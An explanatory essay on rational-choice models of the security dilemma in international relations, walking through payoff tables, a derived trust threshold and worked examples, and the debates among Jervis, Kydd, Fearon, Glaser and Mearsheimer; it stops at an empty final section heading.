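# Rational-choice models of the security dilemma under uncertainty about opponents' types

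## What the security dilemma is and why it matters whether the actors are rational

A security dilemma arises when the steps one actor takes to be safer make another less safe. The idea comes from the study of international politics, where no authority stands above states to make and enforce rules. A government that buys weapons purely for protection may frighten a neighbour into buying weapons too, leaving the first government with more to fear than before. Scholars have used the idea to explain arms races and wars between states that all would have been content to be left alone. They disagree about whether these outcomes occur only when someone reasons badly.

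The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term, started from groups that live alongside each other with no higher authority over them in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950). Such groups worry about attack and domination, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Because nobody can ever feel entirely safe, the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" has no natural stopping point.

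The historian Herbert Butterfield came to a similar view by studying past wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he wrote that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians who return to it long afterwards often find that both sides were half in the right, one perhaps too wilful and the other perhaps too proud, and that behind the conflict lay a "terrible predicament".

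Herz and Butterfield differed over where the fear comes from. According to *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008), Herz saw fear as creating a structure of conflict between groups, whereas Butterfield traced the fear to people's inability to grasp that their own peaceful intentions could look threatening to others. Actors who fully understood each other's fear might therefore escape the dilemma on Butterfield's account, but might still arm on Herz's.

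Robert Jervis, another political scientist, gave the idea its standard form. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts states with individuals, who can bar their windows or avoid dark streets. Most such precautions alarm only criminals, but states have fewer ways to protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because the German fleet was directed against Britain, but the British fleet already threatened German colonies and trade.

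### The stag hunt and the payoff table

Jervis described the incentives with two games, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, several hunters can trap a stag if all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the rest get nothing. Each hunter would most like everyone to cooperate, but he will leave his post if he expects another to leave. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would most like to exploit a partner who cooperates, and in a single play the only rational course is to defect.

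*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) gives an actor's payoffs in the stag hunt as follows, where restraint means any peaceful action and hostility means arming or attacking.

| | Opponent shows restraint | Opponent acts hostilely |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor shows restraint** | 1 | −l |
| **Actor acts hostilely** | g | 0 |

Here g < 1 is what an actor gets by striking a restrained opponent, and l > 0 is what it loses when it is restrained and the opponent strikes. If g = 0.5 and l = 2, for example, the actor prefers mutual restraint (1) to exploiting the other (0.5), but would rather act hostilely (0) than be exploited (−2). An actor with these preferences is a security seeker. If g is instead above 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which hostility is the better choice whatever the other side does, and the actor is a greedy type.

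Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that some authors use "security dilemma" for games of the prisoner's dilemma kind. The choice of game matters because conflict is a puzzle only in the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, two greedy actors fight because each wants to, even if neither fears the other.

Real planners have drawn up such rankings. Jervis found one in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither built, which is worth 1 in the table.

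Jervis argues that the loss from being exploited, l in the table, drives the dilemma more than any other factor. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today may leave the stag hunt to catch a rabbit, even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because the sea protected it. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

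This loss depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence, which Jervis split into two questions. The first, which bears mainly on arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second, which bears on crises, is whether a state with its existing forces does better to strike first or to absorb the blow. Where striking first is better, both g and l rise, and each side has reason to fear that the other will strike out of fear, which the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Before 1914 European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilization, but the war showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Jervis argued that if the leaders had known how strong the defence was, they would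 have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

He also asked whether defensive weapons differ visibly from offensive ones, since a state with purely defensive arms could make itself safe without frightening others. Booth and Wheeler are sceptical, because defensive weapons can support an attack if the state also has offensive ones. Russian and Chinese planners have interpreted American missile defence this way.

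### Mutual fear or unpunished aggression

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis describes two rival accounts of how wars begin. In the spiral model, each side arms or threatens in the hope of making the other back down, but the other wants only security, becomes afraid and responds the same way. In the deterrence model, the opponent is an aggressor who sees concessions as weakness and pushes further. Because firmness causes war in the first model but would have prevented it in the second, a government that cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces cannot tell which policy is dangerous. Jervis uses Britain in the 1930s as an example of too little firmness. Partly because of their views about how the First World War had started, the British were ready to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances, and they followed a policy that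 would have suited a Germany with those limited aims.

In Jervis's account, error causes much of the spiral. Statesmen fail to see that their own arms may alarm others, so they also fail to see that others may arm out of alarm. A government convinced that everyone knows its intentions are peaceful will conclude that anyone who objects to its weapons must be planning aggression. When the United States Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that a nation which felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

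The political scientist Charles Glaser counts Jervis's 1978 article among the most important of recent decades, but he wrote in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that Jervis "does not really explain how rational states can spiral". In Jervis's account, states often cannot infer motives from military forces, so they tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected that a state that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its estimate, and that assuming the worst can itself lead to needlessly provocative policies. Others defend assuming the worst, including Barry Posen, whom Booth and Wheeler quote as advising that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". But the worst can be possible without being likely, and a rational account of the spiral has to work with probabilities.

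Whether the actors are rational affects how spirals can be prevented. If spirals come from failures of empathy, better diplomats and better history books should prevent many of them. But if accurate reasoning can also produce a spiral, understanding the other side's fear will not be enough. The actors will need either different payoffs or evidence that distinguishes security seekers from greedy types.

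### Why rational players might not choose peace

Suppose two security seekers know each other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, note that this game has two Nash equilibria, or pairs of actions from which neither player gains by departing alone: mutual restraint, which gives each player 1, and mutual hostility. War is still possible because hostility is the best response to expected hostility. But both players prefer peace and both know this, so it is hard to see why they would expect the worse outcome.

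In 1651, Thomas Hobbes gave a reason for conflict that Baliga and Sjöström find striking. Some men, he wrote, take pleasure in conquest beyond what their security requires, so others who would gladly live within modest bounds must also attack to survive. A few greedy actors may be enough to make the rest behave like them. The argument depends on players not knowing which type of opponent they face, and game theorists now have the tools to state it precisely.

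A lecturer pairs students at random to write a joint paper. Most are conscientious. They want to work if their partner works, but would hate to do it all alone. One in ten idles whatever the partner does. A student's preferences are their *type*, which the partner cannot see. The *prior* is the probability a student gives to having drawn an idler before seeing any evidence, which here is one in ten. If the lecturer reads this figure aloud to the whole class, it becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. If she instead sent each student a private note, they would all know the figure but not what their partners believed. Beliefs about what others believe are *higher-order beliefs*.

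Suppose a conscientious student has the payoffs in the table, with working in place of restraint and idling in place of hostility. If conscientious partners work, working is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average and idling is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the student works. A student who assumed the worst of every partner would idle and get 0.25 less on average. "Conscientious students work and idlers idle" is a *Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which every type does its best given its beliefs and the others' strategies. "Nobody works" is also an equilibrium, as mutual hostility was before.

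Now suppose the partner turns up late to the first meeting, as half of all idlers and one in nine conscientious students do. The student revises the estimate using *Bayes' rule*. Of a hundred students, five of the ten idlers come late, and so do ten of the ninety conscientious ones. Five of the fifteen latecomers are idlers, so the probability that the partner is an idler rises from one in ten to one in three. Working is now worth 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 even if every conscientious partner works, and idling is worth 1/3. The estimate has passed the trust threshold, the highest mistrust at which restraint can still be an equilibrium, which is 0.2 with these numbers, so the student stops working. A conscientious partner, who knows what lateness suggests, foresees this and stops too.

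Neither has made an error. The student's belief is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probability matches the actual frequency, because one in three latecomers is an idler. But in two out of three such cases, the student has given up on somebody who wanted to work. Good calibration guarantees that beliefs are right on average over many partners, but it doesn't guarantee that a belief about any one partner is right.

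The models also do not strictly require actors' beliefs to be calibrated. Mistrust, m, is the probability an actor assigns to its opponent being greedy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky observe that m can be the true frequency of greedy opponents or whatever the actor happens to believe, and that the analysis is the same as long as both sides know m and know that they share it. Rationality here means holding consistent beliefs and choosing the best action given them, so a rational actor can still start with a prior that is much too pessimistic about its opponent.

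### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

The student with the late partner was uncertain only about the partner's type. Actors in a real conflict are usually uncertain about more, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. *Misperception* is imperfect observation of what the adversary has done. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the adversary has itself observed, or how much it currently trusts you.

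They illustrate all three with Athens and Sparta. Mistrust arose because Sparta could not be sure whether the Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese, or how strong their navy was. Misperception could occur if a junior Athenian commander acted more aggressively than his leaders wished and Sparta mistook his action for theirs. And if Athens expanded its fleet believing that Sparta would see this as routine, but Sparta saw a threat, Athens would misunderstand what Sparta had seen. A recent example of this last problem is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans thought consistent with the status quo but China took as a significant escalation.

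Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misperception" differently from Jervis, who meant errors of judgement and other psychological failings. In their sense, a perfectly rational actor can misperceive, because the evidence itself can be misleading. Misunderstanding requires private observations. If both sides see the same unclear evidence about an incident, they may both be wrong about it, but each knows what the other saw.

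The simplest version of the game involves only mistrust. Both sides choose once and simultaneously, so there is no earlier action to misread. Because m is common knowledge, neither side can be wrong about how much the other trusts it.

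## How much trust peace requires

In the one-shot game, each side is either a security seeker, with g below 1, or a greedy type, with g above 1. Both types have l above 0. A greedy type still prefers mutual restraint (1) to mutual hostility (0), but it would like exploiting a restrained neighbour best.

Instead of specifying the greedy type's payoffs, Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that it always acts hostilely, which has nearly the same effect. They also assume that the two sides' types are independent, so a peaceful government can't infer from its own type that its neighbour is probably peaceful too.

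### Deriving the threshold

Take a security seeker with mistrust m, and suppose it expects the other side to show restraint unless the other side is greedy. If it shows restraint itself, it gets 1 with probability 1 − m and loses l with probability m, which is worth

(1 − m) − ml.

If it acts hostilely, it gets g from a restrained opponent and 0 from a greedy one, which is worth

(1 − m)g.

Restraint is at least as good as hostility when (1 − m) − ml ≥ (1 − m)g. Collecting the terms in 1 − m on the left gives

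(1 − m)(1 − g) ≥ ml,

and solving for m gives the trust threshold:

m ≤ m* = (1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

In the second-to-last line, the security seeker compares what it gains from restraint if the opponent is peaceful, 1 − g, with what it loses if the opponent isn't, l. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, it gains 0.5 or loses 2, so it must be at least 80% sure that the opponent is peaceful, and m* is 0.5/2.5 = 0.20. With g = 0.2 and l = 0.8, the possible gain and loss are both 0.8, so being 50% sure is enough, and m* is 0.8/1.6 = 0.50.

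If both of these security seekers have a mistrust of 0.3, the two cases differ only in their stakes. In the first case, restraint is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and hostility 0.35, so peace is impossible. In the second, restraint is worth 0.7 − 0.24 = 0.46 and hostility only 0.14, so peace is possible.

Scholars of international relations often call g the first-strike advantage and l the second-strike disadvantage. Raising either one lowers the threshold, as these examples show.

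| First-strike advantage (g) | Second-strike disadvantage (l) | Trust threshold (m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

As g approaches 1, the threshold falls towards zero, because restraint then gains almost nothing even against a peaceful opponent. As l approaches 0, the threshold rises towards 1, because a state then loses little if it is struck. Fortifying a border can lower both numbers, because it reduces what the defender would lose in a surprise attack and what the neighbour would gain by launching one. If two states that start at g = 0.5 and l = 2 both fortify until g = 0.2 and l = 0.8, they can keep the peace with two and a half times as much mistrust.

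The value of peace also matters, though this is hard to see in the payoff table because mutual restraint is fixed at 1 and mutual hostility at 0. Suppose trade doubles the value of peace and leaves the other three outcomes unchanged. Restraint towards a peaceful opponent then gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the threshold rises from 0.20 to 1.5/3.5, about 0.43.

The effect of more destructive weapons depends on whether a successful surprise attacker also suffers the extra damage. If every violent outcome becomes one unit worse, including a successful surprise attack, the threshold again rises to 0.43. But if the successful attacker escapes the extra damage, the threshold stays at 0.20, because the advantage of restraint over attack against a peaceful opponent is unchanged and being struck first is still two units worse than fighting from the start.

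### Both sides need to trust

Two states can both end up arming even when only one doubts the other's motives. Suppose everybody knows that North is a security seeker, but North puts the chance that South is greedy at 0.3. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, North expects a payoff of 0.1 from restraint and 0.35 from hostility, so it arms. Even if South is also a security seeker and has no doubts about North's motives, it knows how much North mistrusts it and can work out that North will arm. Restraint would then give South a payoff of −2, so it arms as well.

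In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a peaceful equilibrium therefore exists if the larger of the two sides' levels of mistrust is at or below the threshold. If it is above, mutual hostility is the only equilibrium, however much the other side trusts its opponent.

North can't save the peace by proving its good intentions, because South already believes in them. South has to prove its own good intentions to North, but it doesn't mistrust North and may not see what it has to prove.

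Acemoglu and Wolitzky give both sides the same payoffs for simplicity. If the payoffs differ, each side has its own threshold, and the more vulnerable side can decide the outcome for both. For example, suppose an island has l = 0.5 and a landlocked state has l = 2, while both have g = 0.5 and a mistrust of 0.3. The island's threshold is 0.50, so it would show restraint if it expected the same in return. But the landlocked state's threshold is 0.20, so it arms, and the island foresees this and arms too. Jervis explained Britain's patience after the Napoleonic Wars by its safe position, but in this game a safe position is enough for peace only if the neighbour feels safe as well.

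### Why trust does not guarantee peace

Mutual hostility remains an equilibrium even when both sides are below the threshold, because hostility is still the best response to expected hostility.

A security seeker's best choice depends on how likely its opponent is to act hostilely, whatever the motive. Let p be that probability. Restraint is the best choice only if p is at most m*. Greedy opponents contribute m to p, and the rest comes from security seekers who act hostilely out of fear. If a fraction q of security seekers would do this, then p = m + (1 − m)q. With m = 0.1 and m* = 0.20, q can be at most one in nine. Even a government that is 90% sure its rival is peaceful would therefore not choose restraint if it thought more than one in nine peaceful rivals would act out of fear.

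At exactly one in nine, each side is indifferent between restraint and hostility. This gives a third equilibrium, in which security seekers randomly choose hostility one time in nine. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention such an equilibrium but set it aside. Two governments seem unlikely to stay there for long, since any further doubt would make hostility the better choice for both.

The hostile equilibrium persists because both sides move at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a game in which one side moves first. If the second side always sees that move correctly, a peaceful second mover answers restraint with restraint, because it knows that the first mover isn't greedy. It answers hostility with hostility, so the first mover can no longer collect g by striking. The first mover then chooses restraint if (1 − m) − ml is greater than 0, which with l = 2 means that its mistrust is below one in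 three. Below that level, mutual hostility between security seekers is no longer an equilibrium. Moving in sequence prevents this hostility less reliably if the second side can misread the first move.

### Kydd's Bayesian realism

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd built a theory of international politics around the level of trust. He called it Bayesian realism, after Bayes' rule, and offered it as an alternative to offensive and defensive realism. As Acharya and Ramsay (2013) describe the dispute in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer argue that where no authority stands above states, fear of a rival's intentions can keep even two security seekers from cooperating. Defensive realists such as Glaser reply that security seekers who recognize each other should not find cooperation difficult, and that uncertainty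 alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

In Acharya and Ramsay's account, both schools treat states as always seeking security, whereas Kydd lets states' preferences and the level of trust between them vary. Two states under the same anarchy can then have a peaceful or hostile relationship, depending on how likely each thinks it is that the other is greedy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky read Mearsheimer a little differently from Acharya and Ramsay and think he emphasizes expansionist motives as well as fear.

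One of Mearsheimer's "bedrock assumptions" is that states can never be certain about each other's intentions. In the game, this means only that m is above zero. Two states with a mistrust of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.20 can keep the peace despite their uncertainty. The offensive realist needs the stronger claim that mistrust is usually high, or that the gain from striking first is so large that even a little mistrust exceeds the threshold. The defensive realist's claim also needs qualifying, because recognition has to be mutual, and the hostile equilibrium remains even when it is.

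Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the usual explanation of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player would like to exploit the other but holds back for fear of later punishment, so the two can cooperate for years without trusting each other in Kydd's sense.

Kydd used the theory to reexamine the origins of the Cold War. Revisionist historians had described a tragic spiral between two states that both wanted security. Kydd sided with the older view that a security-minded and initially trusting United States faced a suspicious and possibly expansionist Soviet Union.

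Nobody observes m directly, which is a problem for any account of this kind. If two states fight, a historian can always say afterwards that mistrust was above the threshold, and if they don't, that it was below. The explanation is convincing only if there is evidence of what leaders believed apart from the outcome, such as their private papers. Kydd therefore treated his models as a guide to the evidence historians should look for, and did not present his case studies as tests of them.

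Some statistical evidence supports the idea that trust varies and that past violence lowers it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Besley and Reynal-Querol, who found that African regions with more conflict between 1400 and 1700 had more conflict after independence and lower trust in surveys. They also cite Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, who found that ethnic fighting in Uganda in the early 2000s reduced trust and strengthened ethnic identity. But a survey question about trusting people in general doesn't measure the probability that a particular rival is greedy, so we can't use these results to identify which groups are above the threshold.

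### Fearon's objection to two types and two actions

The political scientist James Fearon criticized models of this form in "Two States, Two Types, Two Actions" (2011), whose title lists their simplifications. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who make the same simplifications, cite it as a "constructive critique".

A model with only two actions leaves out every policy between full restraint and outright hostility. A real government can hedge by building enough arms to blunt an attack without posing much threat of attacking. Suppose hedging pays 0.8 against an opponent that also hedges and −0.4 against a hostile one, and that attacking a hedger pays 0.3. At a mistrust of 0.3, a security seeker facing other hedgers gets 0.56 − 0.12 = 0.44 from hedging and 0.21 from hostility. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, full restraint is worth at most 0.1, even if hedgers treat a restrained state as well as restrained opponents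 would. The two-action game with these values allows only hostility at this level of mistrust. With hedging as a third action, the two sides can settle on moderate arms and avoid war.

But a wider choice of arms can also produce costly competition without mistrust. In Fearon's (2018) *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack in each period. Their arms also affect how they settle other disputes. Arming to deter a rival is expensive, so it makes the status quo less valuable to a state and attack relatively more attractive. Its rival then has to arm more to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too. The states can agree to limit this competition, but only as far as each can still deter the other. More trust would not remove the waste in Fearon's model, because it doesn't come from peaceful states being unsure whether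 their rivals want territory.

The restriction to two types creates a different problem. A greedy type acts hostilely whatever it faces, so a security seeker's weapons can limit the harm from that hostility but cannot deter it. The game therefore captures Jervis's spiral model but not his deterrence model, for which Acemoglu and Wolitzky need a separate game. Having only two types also excludes differences among security seekers, some of whom may fear attack much more than others. Models with a continuum of types show that such differences can spread fear.

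Acharya and Ramsay relax another assumption, that the payoff from a first strike is common knowledge. In their model, each side has its own, possibly imperfect, information about whether military technology favours attack. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if it does and a stag hunt if it doesn't. Both sides may be certain that the game is a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, but still have doubts at some higher order of belief. Cooperation can then fail even when each state is certain that the other is trustworthy. They think Kydd's kind of uncertainty fits the Second World War, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order, and theirs fits the First, when states were unsure what an offensive could achieve.

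Still, the simple game was built to show that rational security seekers can end up in conflict, and one clear example is enough for that. Having only two types makes it easy to see that mistrust is responsible. Part of the result also holds with more types. Given a security seeker's own g and l, restraint is its best choice only if the probability of hostile action is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l), however many types of opponent there are. Adding types changes how beliefs about motives translate into beliefs about actions.

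In *International Relations Theory*, Kydd calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter" but thinks it may be close enough in some contexts. By the same standard, the two-type game is a reasonable guide to whether a change in g or l makes peace easier, but a poor one to whether a particular pair of governments can stay at peace with a mistrust of 0.19 and not 0.21.

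## Glaser's theory of what a rational state should do

The two-type game takes g, l and m as given, but a real government has to work out from its own circumstances whether arming will make it safer. In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser (2010) set out what it should consider, arguing against the view that anarchy always forces great powers to seek security at one another's expense. Glaser argues in words rather than equations, and Kydd, in an endorsement of the book, called its theory "non-formal".

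1. No authority stands above states to enforce agreements or prevent the use of force.
2. Each state acts as a single rational agent with a well-defined national interest.
3. A state's best strategy depends on its own motives, meaning whether it wants only to protect what it has or also wants more.
4. The best strategy also depends on what the state's forces can achieve. This is a matter of its power, of whether attack is easier than defence, and of whether the forces that protect it could also attack.
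5. The best strategy depends as well on what the state knows about its opponent's motives, because a security seeker will probably return cooperation and a greedy state will probably exploit it.
6. Anarchy is the same for every state, while motives, material conditions and information vary. Anarchy alone therefore cannot make competition the best strategy for all of them.

In a summary of the book for his university's magazine, GW Research (2011), Glaser concedes that states are not really rational, unitary actors, but he assumes they are in order to isolate the pressures from the international system. He also thinks it is a "grave mistake" to consider only a state's power, meaning the resources it can turn into military forces. A weak state surrounded by ocean, or one whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack, may be able to protect itself from a much richer state.

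Most of this fits the payoff table. A state's motives determine whether its g is below or above 1. Material conditions determine the sizes of g and l, which set the trust threshold. Information about the opponent determines m.

Power is harder to fit into the model, because it changes what a state gets from mutual hostility, which is 0 in the table. Suppose a strong state expects to do well in an arms race, so that mutual hostility is worth h to it. Its threshold becomes (1 − g)/(1 − g + l + h), where l + h is the difference between competing from the start and letting the other side get ahead. With g = 0.5, l = 2 and h = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.20 to about 0.17, so the strong state has slightly more reason to compete. But if it could also use its strength to recover from a surprise, so that l falls to 1, the threshold rises to 0.25. Power makes a state more willing to cooperate only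 if it reduces the loss from trusting the wrong opponent by more than it raises the value of competing.

### The risks of competing and of cooperating

Realists such as Kenneth Waltz stressed that cooperation is dangerous because the other side may cheat. A state that limits its forces while a greedy rival secretly builds more could lose a war it would otherwise have deterred.

Competition can also make a state less safe, even if the state keeps up in the race. In *Fear Factor* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Glaser uses the example of missiles that carry several nuclear warheads, each with its own target. The United States and the Soviet Union both deployed them in the second half of the Cold War to make themselves more secure. As a result, American land-based missiles became more vulnerable, and Washington worried intensely about its nuclear forces. The competition also strained relations,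 which made the vulnerability seem more dangerous. Glaser thinks that both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed these weapons, and that an agreement in the 1970s to ban them would have helped the United States.

The two governments did limit missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 essentially banned systems that could have protected either side from retaliation after it launched a nuclear attack. Each side kept the missiles that deterred the other, so neither had to rely on the other's good intentions for its survival.

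Whether competition or cooperation is safer depends partly on the two material conditions that Jervis combined into four possible worlds. If defence is easier than attack and defensive forces are of little use for attacking, a security seeker can protect itself without frightening anyone, and it needs little trust. In the opposite world, attack is easier and offensive and defensive forces look alike, so a state that arms looks like an aggressor and a state that does not may become a victim. The other two worlds are less extreme. Where defence is easier but forces look alike, each side can still offset the other's build-up fairly cheaply. Where attack is easier but forces look different, a state that buys only defences can show that it is doing so, though it may have to spend a lot to be safe.

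Information about motives matters most when material conditions are bad. Cooperation is less risky if the opponent probably wants only security, and an opponent that responds with restraint gives evidence about its motives. If the opponent is probably greedy, an arms race can be a state's best option because not racing would be even more dangerous.

### The same balance of power with different information

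Glaser points out that the United States worries much more about the prospect of a nuclear Iran than about Britain's existing nuclear arsenal. It is confident that Britain wants only security, but fears that Iran might want to overturn the status quo.

Iran and Britain differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect of information requires an invented case. Suppose a country and its neighbour have equal armies, with g = 0.5 and l = 2. Everyone knows that the country wants only security and that 30% of such neighbours are greedy.

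If the country knows nothing else about its neighbour, its mistrust of 0.3 exceeds the threshold of 0.20, so both sides arm, as North and South did. In 70 cases out of 100, two security seekers end up hostile to each other, and the country gets 0 every time.

Suppose foreign inspectors publish a report on the neighbour's intentions, and they judge nine in ten neighbours of each type correctly. Out of 70 peaceful neighbours and 30 greedy ones, they report favourably on 63 of the peaceful and 3 of the greedy. After a favourable report, the country's mistrust is 3/66, or about 0.05, so peace is possible. After an unfavourable report, its mistrust is 27/34, or about 0.79, and both sides arm.

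If the two sides keep the peace whenever they can, then in 63 of 100 cases the country gets 1, in 3 it loses 2, and in the other 34 it gets 0. Its average payoff rises from 0 to 0.57, although the armies and the border are the same as before. Two security seekers now end up hostile in only 7 of the 100 cases. But in 3 cases a greedy neighbour fools the inspectors and exploits the country, a risk the country avoided when it armed against everybody.

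The same report is worth less where defence is easier. With g = 0.2 and l = 0.8, the country can keep the peace at a mistrust of 0.3 even without the inspectors, and it gets 0.46 on average. The inspectors raise that average only to 0.61.

American debates about the Soviet Union had a similar structure. In Glaser's account, hawks thought the Soviet Union was highly revisionist and wanted more military strength to deter it, whereas doves thought it was mainly insecure and wanted policies that would reduce its fear. If the threshold were 0.20, a hawk with a mistrust of 0.4 and a dove with a mistrust of 0.1 could agree completely about military capabilities and still recommend opposite policies. If the threshold were 0.50, both could recommend restraint while still disagreeing about Soviet motives.

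Glaser used this reasoning in 2011 to argue that China's rise need not cause as intense a military competition as many realists expected. The Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons give both China and the United States a large defensive advantage, so each can protect its vital interests without knowing exactly what the other wants. Taiwan was the main exception, and he thought the United States might have to revise its policy there to maintain good relations with China.

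### A prescription for states

Glaser describes the book as developing "a theory of what states should do to achieve their goals". Jack Snyder, another defensive realist, wrote in an endorsement that Glaser explains "how states' leaders should behave if they have their wits about them". The theory therefore gives a standard for judging decisions. A government that arms when restraint would have made it safer has made a mistake by this standard, but the mistake doesn't refute the theory.

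Glaser finds three such mistakes among the large arms races of the last century or so. Germany should not have started a naval race with Britain at the start of the twentieth century, Japan should not have entered one with the United States in the 1930s, and the United States should not have begun building multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s. He thinks each policy reduced the state's own security and that better alternatives existed.

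These judgements limit what the two-type game can explain. In the game, security seekers can rationally compete, and Glaser agrees that competition, or even war, is sometimes their best strategy. But if he is right about these arms races, at least one side in each was not following its best strategy, so mistrust great enough to justify arming does not explain what it did.

The judgements are also hard to check because they depend on what would have happened if the state had chosen differently. Someone who thinks Germany's naval race was a mistake has to show that Germany would have been safer without it, given what its leaders could have known then. It is not enough to show that the race ended badly, since a reasonable decision can still have a bad outcome.

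### Mearsheimer's two objections

In *Realists as Idealists*, a review of Glaser's book in *Security Studies*, Mearsheimer (2011) doubts that the balance between attack and defence is a useful concept, and he doesn't think states can meaningfully signal their intentions. Either point would undermine much of the theory, but he sets both aside and asks how useful Glaser's advice would be if the theory were sound.

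Mearsheimer's first objection is that great powers often do not behave as Glaser recommends. Other defensive realists have faced the same difficulty, and Snyder and Stephen Van Evera added explanations from inside the state. Snyder argued that political systems in which powerful interest groups trade favours are especially prone to foolish foreign policies, while democracies and unified oligarchies are likely to do better. If democracy spread, Snyder could expect more states to act sensibly. Glaser has no comparable account of why states act recklessly, so in Mearsheimer's view he cannot say what would make them stop. Policymakers around the world would have to change how they think, and Glaser gives no reason to expect this.

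This is an objection to the theory's usefulness and explanatory power, not to its advice. Germany's naval race is evidence against the claim that states usually choose well, but it isn't evidence that Germany chose well.

Mearsheimer also says that Glaser "concedes that his theory has little explanatory power", but Glaser wrote in GW Research that the theory was meant to help explain the past as well as prescribe policy, and that he uses it in the book to explain the end of the Cold War and Hitler's pursuit of hegemony in Europe. A theory of rational choice can explain a rational decision, but when a decision was not rational, the theory can only show that something else needs explaining, and that requires an account like Snyder's. On this reading the two approaches are compatible, and how much Glaser explains depends on how often states choose well. Mearsheimer thinks states do so more often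 than defensive realists believe, because he often sees strategic calculation where they see recklessness. He accepts Glaser's reading of history only for the sake of argument.

His second objection concerns what he calls first movers, the first states to adopt Glaser's theory (not the side that moves first in a game). Glaser's advice is for a state "facing a rational adversary". But by his own account, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany started wars that ended in their destruction, so the first state to become rational would probably have reckless neighbours.

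Mearsheimer thinks such a state could not rely on defence. Reckless governments are harder to deter because domestic politics may push them into wars they should avoid and because they misjudge the balance of power. Allies might leave the fighting to others or behave foolishly themselves. The safest course would often be to become much stronger than everyone else and to seriously consider preventive war against a rising power. A state that wanted only to survive would then act much as offensive realists expect.

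The two-type game can represent part of this argument. Poor judgement, like fear, makes an opponent more likely to act hostilely. Suppose a state's mistrust is 0.1 and one in five peaceful opponents would attack through poor judgement. The probability of hostile action is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. This exceeds the threshold of 0.20, so a rational state should arm even though it is 90% sure that its opponent isn't greedy.

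But with g = 0.2 and l = 0.8, a risk of 0.28 is well below the threshold of 0.50, so restraint is still the better choice. Mearsheimer said he would judge the theory on its own terms, and in the theory, how much a reckless neighbour matters depends partly on how easy defence is. A reason to arm is also not necessarily a reason for preventive war, since a state might protect itself from a blunder by strengthening its defences.

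His proposed remedy also has a drawback, which he acknowledges. A reckless state that sees a rational neighbour seeking dominance will feel more threatened and may respond more aggressively. If a build-up raises the chance of attack from, say, 0.28 to 0.5, the added strength may not make up for the added danger. Mearsheimer replies that states will sometimes go on the offensive anyway. That is a plausible prediction, but it doesn't show that doing so is usually their best choice.

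Glaser can therefore accept that recklessness sometimes makes competition rational, since he already allows that the environment can do this. He would have to drop his restriction to rational adversaries and treat the opponent's judgement as another thing the state needs information about. The remaining disagreement is about how often the danger is large enough to matter. Copeland (2011), in the same journal issue, raised the related doubt that other rationalist arguments may limit how widely Glaser's theory applies. A state may also know what its rival wants now and still worry about what that rival will want in twenty years.

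### States that are both greedy and insecure

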